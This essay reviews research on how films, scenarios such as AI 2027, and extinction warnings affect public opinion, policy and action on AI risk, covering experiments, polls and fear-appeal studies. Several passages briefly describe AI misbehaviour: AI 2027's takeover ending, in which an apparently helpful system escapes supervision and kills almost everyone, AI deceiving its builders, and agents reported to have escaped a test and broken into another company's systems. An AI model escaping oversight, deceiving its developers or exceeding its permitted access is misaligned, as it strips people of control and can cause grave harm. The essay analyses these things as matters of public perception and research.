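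Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after *The Day After* was broadcast that evening. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change. Support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose, apparently because people rally to a leader when they feel threatened. According to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, as many as eight in ten Americans had already backed a nuclear weapons freeze the year before, so the film had few people left to convert. The telephone lines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, although many news reports led with the people who were upset. A television programme followed two families, one for the freeze and one against. Both saw the film as an argument for disarmament, which one husband dismissed as propaganda, and neither family changed its opinion.

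Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, did find changes, because they asked about other things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were more pessimistic about their chances of surviving a nuclear war, less keen to survive one, and less confident that they could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the broadcast.

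Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to its publicity. They may be right, but comparing answers from before and after the broadcast can't separate the film's effect from that of other news. Within days of the broadcast, the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. The difference between viewers and non-viewers is better evidence, though viewers had chosen to watch. People who said they intended to act may also not have done so. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this study when they list *The Day After* among films that succeeded in mobilising the public, a stronger claim than the study's results support.

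*The Day After*, the most-watched television film in American history up to then, did not change viewers' opinions of nuclear policy. Researchers did not ask these viewers about AI, and nuclear weapons were familiar in a way that superintelligence is not, but a less serious film about robots would probably not have much more effect.

### Why disaster is easier to picture

Films may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews about the long-term future of AI and robots with 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The students first described a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected.

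Students quickly described bad futures, often by naming a film. When asked for one, a student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and more modest, such as better healthcare or a robot that did the washing-up. One man said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them.

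Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most saw some truth in it but thought it greatly exaggerated. They placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT, although some felt these tools made the films seem less far-fetched.

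Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap". They suggest that people who can picture only the bad future will find it hard to work towards a good one. They also think real concerns may lose credibility because they resemble film plots, as in Sandberg's silliness heuristic, but they inferred this from the interviews and did not measure it. Their sample was small, young and urban, and the interviews can't show that films caused the gap. Disaster may be easier to describe for other reasons, such as one student's point that a world where everybody is happy doesn't have much of a story.

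### Films and presidents

A film that has little effect on the public could still matter if someone in power watches it. The best-known example is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer from his bedroom. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting, he described the plot at length and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, reports that General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned a week later and said "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers.

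The story has spread widely. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, and West Point's Modern War Institute published a note on a talk in which Kaplan told the story to cadets. But these accounts all go back to Kaplan, so they add little evidence beyond his own account. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* also takes the date of the question from him, though it promises memories from people who were in the room when Reagan watched the film.

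Kaplan's account gives specific dates, names and documents, and it makes a good case that the film prompted the president's question and that the question prompted a review. It is less clear whether the directive would have come without the film. Vessey's staff needed only a week to confirm the danger, so somebody in government must already have known about it. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, so the film brought the president an expert's warning, which he then asked other experts to check.

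*The Day After* affected Reagan's mood, but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed", and by Overpeck's account it showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. He still went on installing missiles in Europe, and he concluded that his planned defence against Soviet missiles, announced eight months before the broadcast, was more urgent than ever.

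The evidence is weaker for Joe Biden. At most, a film added to a worry about AI that he already had. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the AP that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed had direct access to Biden, but he did not claim that the film led to the order, and he also described Biden's reactions to faked images of himself and to cloned voices. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies by the end of July, the month the film came out.

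### AI 2027

Some researchers have written stories of their own. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve until people can no longer supervise them. In one of its two endings, the companies and governments involved slow down and keep control. In the other, they keep racing, and a system that has seemed helpful for years kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases, without a robot army and before people can fight back.

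The authors said they wrote a story with dates instead of a list of risks because working out a whole sequence made them notice questions they would otherwise have skipped, much as a military exercise does for officers. They said specific predictions also let other people say where they disagreed and see later who was right. As the Budapest interviews illustrate, giving a year also makes it hard for readers to assume that a disaster is a century or two away.

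Trippenbach and colleagues concede that *AI 2027* got media attention but doubt that such attention leads to public action. They suggest that people have poor intuition for exponential growth, so a story that depends on it seems unrealistic. They base this on general psychology research, not on a study of the scenario's readers.

Stories can also mislead in the opposite direction, by seeming too likely. Suppose a scenario has four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. A fifth step with the same odds lowers it to about 17 per cent. Each added detail makes the story less probable, but may also make it easier to picture and so more convincing.

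The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. But because the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second event and 0.14 per cent for the first.

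A reader who finds each month of *AI 2027* believable may greatly overestimate the probability of the full sequence. A reader may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a catastrophe is unlikely because this particular sequence is. If this exact story had a 2 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of a catastrophe by any route could still be 3 per cent or 20 per cent, and a reader couldn't work out which from the story alone.

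In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track, but estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software faults, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, events that it places two years after publication would happen a little over three years after publication.

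Few people who write scenarios later grade them in public, and this grade is unflattering, which is a reason to take it seriously even though the writers graded themselves. The title *AI 2027* has caused more trouble than the forecasts. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but his median estimate, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was 2028, and he has revised it more than once since. Readers who remember only the title will treat the end of 2027 as a pass-or-fail test of the scenario. The yearly grades are also limited because they cover benchmarks, spending and products. A forecaster could get all of those right and still be wrong about whether an AI system would deceive the people who built it.

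## Do warnings of extinction change public opinion or crowd out present harms?

People who publish scenarios such as *AI 2027* want the public to take the danger of losing control over machines more seriously. Some critics fear that this will leave people whom AI already harms worse off. Their argument, the distraction claim, is that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost jobs. In the most direct test of this claim, headlines about extinction made readers slightly more worried about extinction and, as far as the researchers could tell, no less worried about present harms. But the test measured only what individuals think, and much of the distraction claim is about what editors, funders and legislators do.

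### The case that extinction talk distracts

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) think talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate threats in debates about AI. They say it makes headlines easily, and people then give it more weight than it deserves. They compare this to a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the Earth is ending and starts a stampede. They add that people can also overlook other dangers to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes.

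The claim that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms is more serious if the same people lose out every time. Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of companies that profit from AI, which Jecker and colleagues consider a conflict of interest. Already disadvantaged groups have much less say. Jecker and colleagues cite a review of 84 AI ethics documents in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles, and African and South American countries for none.

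Some of the shift in resources is also deliberate. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its main advocates, concedes that it favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, towards preventing extinction. To that extent, longtermists agree with critics who say that money and effort will leave present problems.

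A *Nature* editorial made a related case in June 2023, a month after the extinction statement. In the extract the AI Now Institute republished, the editors argue that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also object that a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominates the conversation while other communities are left out. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, told *Nature* that the industry's open letters were drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert.

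Neither text says that extinction is impossible, and Jecker and colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that takes it seriously alongside other problems. *Nature*'s editors were blunter, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Huw Price, the co-founder of the Cambridge centre, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He argued that it makes sense to work on them together because regulators will have to deal with both and the two are connected.

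Price is right that nobody has to choose one concern and drop the other, but the critics argue that people do so in practice, and only evidence can settle that. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps that would each need support. For example, if investment in AI rises after a wave of warnings, someone who blames the warnings has to show that they caused the rise, when investors were also responding to the success of ChatGPT, and that the extra investment drew attention away from present harms. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well be a distraction. It is less clear that they need talk of extinction to distract people.

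### What happened when people read the headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They found participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

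The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

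Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, participants rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

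The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
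|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
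| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects of extinction headlines on concern about immediate harms are positive, although only one of those six is significant after adjustment. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the effects should be negative.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which is just short of significance after adjustment. It is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments, but it did not reappear in the third study, when Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the question a few weeks later. The p-value reported for the third study implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points, so it could have missed a drop of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42.

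People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people probably think biased software would matter as much as the end of humanity, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how they would weigh one against the other.

Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. And participants answered after reading five headlines once, while the critics are concerned with years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair reading of the experiments. *Worries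 about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating them as proof that the whole distraction claim "simply is not true".

### Editors, funders and legislators

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on institutions, and the evidence about them is patchy. Extinction has not displaced other harms in the news. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, which continued well after the extinction statement. This leaves open whether those risks would have received even more coverage without the statement.

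Some organisations that work on present harms received more money after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These grants count against the idea that funders lost interest in present harms. But funding for all kinds of AI work was growing, so the share going to present harms may still have shrunk.

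Governments have differed on whether to address present harms and extreme risks together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. A few days later, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects close to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That division is reasonable if those processes work, but critics can fairly say that they did not attract heads of government as the summit did.

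Some legislators have taken the distraction claim seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out. The same article argues that even this choice between distant and immediate harms leaves out much of the world, and mentions the misinformation campaigns Kenya suffered before chatbots existed.

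### How far a warning moves people

Extinction warnings can only distract the public if the public notices them. Hoes and Gilardi provide the best evidence that the warnings have some effect, because their study had a control group. The effect was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Other studies have reported more striking changes, but with weaker methods.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears. According to Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023), their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than articles.

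The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from asking people the same question twice, with an obvious hint about the desired answer in between. One of its measures counted anyone whose estimate rose as a success and anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect", so it would find successes even if people were just answering a little inconsistently. The researchers did not check how long the changes lasted. A commenter added that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, so an unadjusted sample of them doesn't represent the public well.

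In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Around 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

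The jump looks bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down. People were also asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so 70 per cent is not a forecast of what will happen.

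Newcomers changed their estimates the most. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs by an average of 12 points, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

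The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group here either, and the speaker co-wrote the paper assessing the talk's persuasiveness. The authors acknowledge the self-selection and the possible pressure to please. The study provides modest evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards.

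In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the effect of describing AI as if it were a person, for instance by writing that a model "thinks". Critics often object to such language. The researchers gave people the same articles with and without it, and it made little or no difference to their views. This fits Carpenter's finding that calling weapons "killer robots" did not change support for a ban.

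To check that reading could change anyone's mind at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the extinction argument.

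The change in views of society is convincing, within limits. The change in views on safety testing is less convincing, because people answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The later questions may have invited more doubt. Hou and colleagues could have compared the Doomsday readers with people who read the neutral articles, but for this test they only compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading.

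### Why polls taken weeks apart seem to disagree

In autumn 2026, after a run of warnings from inside the AI companies, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, a poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The first poll asked about concern and the second about high risk, so the 40-point gap does not mean that public concern fell.

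The level of fear reported from Politico's mid-September poll of 2,064 adults depends heavily on whether the answers are combined. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* uses the combined figure in its headline. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down, and the largest group in it saw only a "moderate" risk. A year earlier, 53 per cent of respondents to a Yahoo and YouGov survey, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, had already said AI was likely to destroy humanity.

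| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
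| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is | 33% high |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be very concerned and still not call the risk high. Quinnipiac also asked only whether AI "could potentially" be a threat, which is easy to agree with. If we count only the strongest answers, the 2026 polls are much closer, with 38 per cent very concerned, 37 per cent seeing a significant risk or near certainty, and 33 per cent seeing a high risk. The match may be partly luck, but "about a third of Americans are seriously worried" summarises the polls better than any of the headlines.

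Even that third may not hold firm views. In the Yahoo survey, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63 per cent that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent must have thought both likely.

Fear for human survival can also be fear of what people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most people worried that AI would act by itself to hurt people, and even more worried about what people would do with it.

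The polls show little sign that worry about extinction has displaced other worries. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. Far fewer saw a high risk of extinction. In an AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Common Dreams cites an AP poll in which the share of Democrats very worried about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to two-thirds.

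These worries were strong before the autumn. Chapman University asks Americans every year what they fear, and it collected its latest answers in the spring. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that corrupt officials ranked first, as usual, while AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. It was the first time that fears about AI had reached the top ten.

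### Party and trust

Concern about extinction was about equally common among liberals and conservatives in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it has since risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

The political gap looks wider on some questions than on others. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on AI's risks in general, which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered very serious. But in Politico's poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views did not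 closely follow party. Some of these polls grouped people by party, some by ideology and some by 2024 vote, which may account for part of the difference.

Americans of all kinds distrust the people who run AI companies, and 74 per cent of those in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them. Yet about half of those in Politico's poll thought that executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. These findings are compatible, since people can believe an executive who says his product is dangerous and still trust him less because he sells it.

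### Why a rise after a warning proves little

Polls recorded worry about AI soon after the warnings of September 2026, but the timing alone does not show that the warnings caused it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August.

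A three-point change in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The warnings may have changed minds about extinction without changing answers to these broader questions, but we could only tell if a pollster had asked the same question about extinction shortly before and after the warnings.

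Even a clear rise in concern would have several possible causes. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, which might worry people even without warnings of extinction. Communities were fighting over data centres, and an election was approaching. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which may have led his opponents to take them more seriously and his supporters less so. The warnings were also partly a response to the summer's events, so even polls taken the day before and the day after could not fully separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events.

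The gap between liberals and conservatives is another reason for caution. Both groups have lived through the same three years of open letters, books and resignations, but only one has become more worried. Either the warnings reached the two groups differently, or something else, such as party loyalty, affected how they interpreted the warnings.

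## Does fear move people to act, and whom does it hurt?

About a third of Americans are seriously worried that AI could end humanity, but a worried person may still do nothing. Since the 1950s psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour. Most of these studies used messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Fear appeals have a modest effect on average, and work better when they tell people what to do. The evidence is weaker for tasks that take effort, and it is hard to apply to a danger that no individual can avert. Fear can also harm the people who feel it, and perhaps others. In April 2026 prosecutors alleged that a man who had written of "impending extinction" had tried to kill the head of OpenAI.

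### What people do with a frightening message

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation, the extended parallel process model. In this model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements, one after the other.

The first is about the threat, which according to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* covers severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to the person judging it). Someone who thinks the threat is trivial or remote loses interest at this point. Someone who takes it seriously becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, which means both whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out.

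Frightened people who see a workable response try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, while those who see none try to control their fear. The second group may stop reading, decide that the threat is exaggerated or turn against whoever warned them. Janis and Feshbach described similar reactions in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. These reactions are not foolish, because if nothing can be done about a danger, the only possible improvement is to feel less afraid of it.

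Suppose a campaign warns that companies are building machines more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control them, and that the machines may kill everyone within 20 years. The harm is extreme and would include the reader. A reader who believes the warning looks for a way to prevent the harm, but the message offers none. Witte's model predicts that many such readers will dismiss the campaigners as cranks or think about something else.

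A second version adds that the legislature will vote next month on a bill to require outside safety tests before a company trains such a machine. The reader's representative is undecided, her staff count the calls they get, and the message gives the phone number. The danger is the same, but the reader can now do something about it in two minutes. The model predicts more calls and less denial, provided readers believe that calls can sway the vote and that the tests would catch a dangerous machine.

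### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the broadest test of these ideas, pooling 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, people who received the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its advice than the comparison group, give or take about 0.07. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had received the frightening message would be closer to the advice about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

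Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, as Witte would expect. But messages without one did not backfire on average, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that fear without a remedy makes things worse. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when they asked for a lasting change of habits.

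Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. In an anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, a low-efficacy message had practically no effect (−0.01) and a high-efficacy message had a large one (0.81), with almost 280 people in each comparison. In a much smaller experiment on bulimia, the low-efficacy message backfired (−0.60). Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion that there are no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire applies to types of message and audience, so a particular warning could still do harm.

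The pooled figure also combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and behaviour is the hardest to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. Researchers still disagree about fear appeals, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites opponents who think they work only in rare cases.

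### Gloom about the climate

Climate researchers have compared how gloomy messages affect easy and effortful actions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

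Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention, but people who read it planted fewer trees. It also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

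People may have planted fewer trees because they felt helpless, since a single tree may seem pointless to someone who has just read about a ruined planet. But they may also have run out of time or patience. The interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and two of them don't sound gloomy, an invitation to work together and a letter to a child about what the writer was doing for the climate. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy message was not among them.

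A warning about AI that spreads widely online may therefore have persuaded few people to do anything more demanding than share it. The climate study also gives reason to distrust confident predictions about what will work. In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists forecast how the interventions would affect Americans' tree planting and did no better than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

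### The case against leading with extinction

In a November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, but they argue that campaigns built on extinction will not produce a civic movement. Three years of prominent warnings had not produced one, and few people had searched Google for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

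Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people might resist messages about extinction. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, which they rely on, such reminders lead people to defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, and so to reject the message. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and none held up. In Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both are reminders of mass death. Dread of death therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

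Their second reason, people's poor intuition for exponential growth, is also one of their objections to *AI 2027*. It mainly affects arguments about how soon AI will become dangerous. Readers can follow the one-sentence statement of 2023 without understanding exponential growth.

Their third reason, that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, is more convincing. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced a machine takeover. Even so, people can care about something as abstract as extinction. In a preliminary study described in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019), most participants judged extinction very bad and wanted governments to spend money to prevent it.

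Schubert and his colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority thought the difference in badness was greater between the first two than between the last two. Significantly fewer thought so after a reminder that humanity could recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe but not from extinction. People seem to think first of the immediate deaths, and to consider the lost future, which many researchers care about most, only when someone brings it up.

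Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare messages. They wrote 18, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first and those about children also did well, while those about extinction came last overall.

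The survey asked people which messages would move them to act, but did not record whether they acted. It also ranked the messages against one another, so the extinction messages could come last and still persuade people. Messages about jobs ranked first, but although people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, they rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They often saw it as their responsibility to retrain.

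The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological mechanisms they describe apply to AI. The prospect of extinction has moved many people to sign the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, though signing takes little effort.

Perceived efficacy, the belief that a response would work, may explain the survey's results better than fear of death does. People can picture a law that protects children from chatbots more easily than one that prevents extinction. The survey can't test this explanation because its themes differed in many other ways too.

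Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. A group that recruits parents to protect children should be honest with them if it mainly hopes to prevent extinction.

### A danger nobody can avert alone

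In most health studies, people who follow the advice protect themselves. Someone who plants a tree does a little good for the climate even if nobody else plants one. But a person who gives up chatbots does almost nothing to prevent superintelligence, whose development depends on a few companies and governments. Most people can influence them only through politics, and only if many others join in.

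To act on an extinction warning, readers have to believe that a group can succeed as well as that the action is easy. The climate experiment gives some support for telling them that a group can succeed. An intervention about the effectiveness of collective action increased support for climate policies, at least among people who already had some belief in climate change, but it didn't increase tree planting.

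Some findings from health research probably apply to warnings about AI. There is no obvious reason why these warnings should backfire just because they are frightening, and a campaign may be more effective if it asks for one phone call rather than a year of meetings. But the average effect of 0.29 comes mostly from messages about familiar dangers with known remedies, and we can't assume it applies to warnings about superintelligence.

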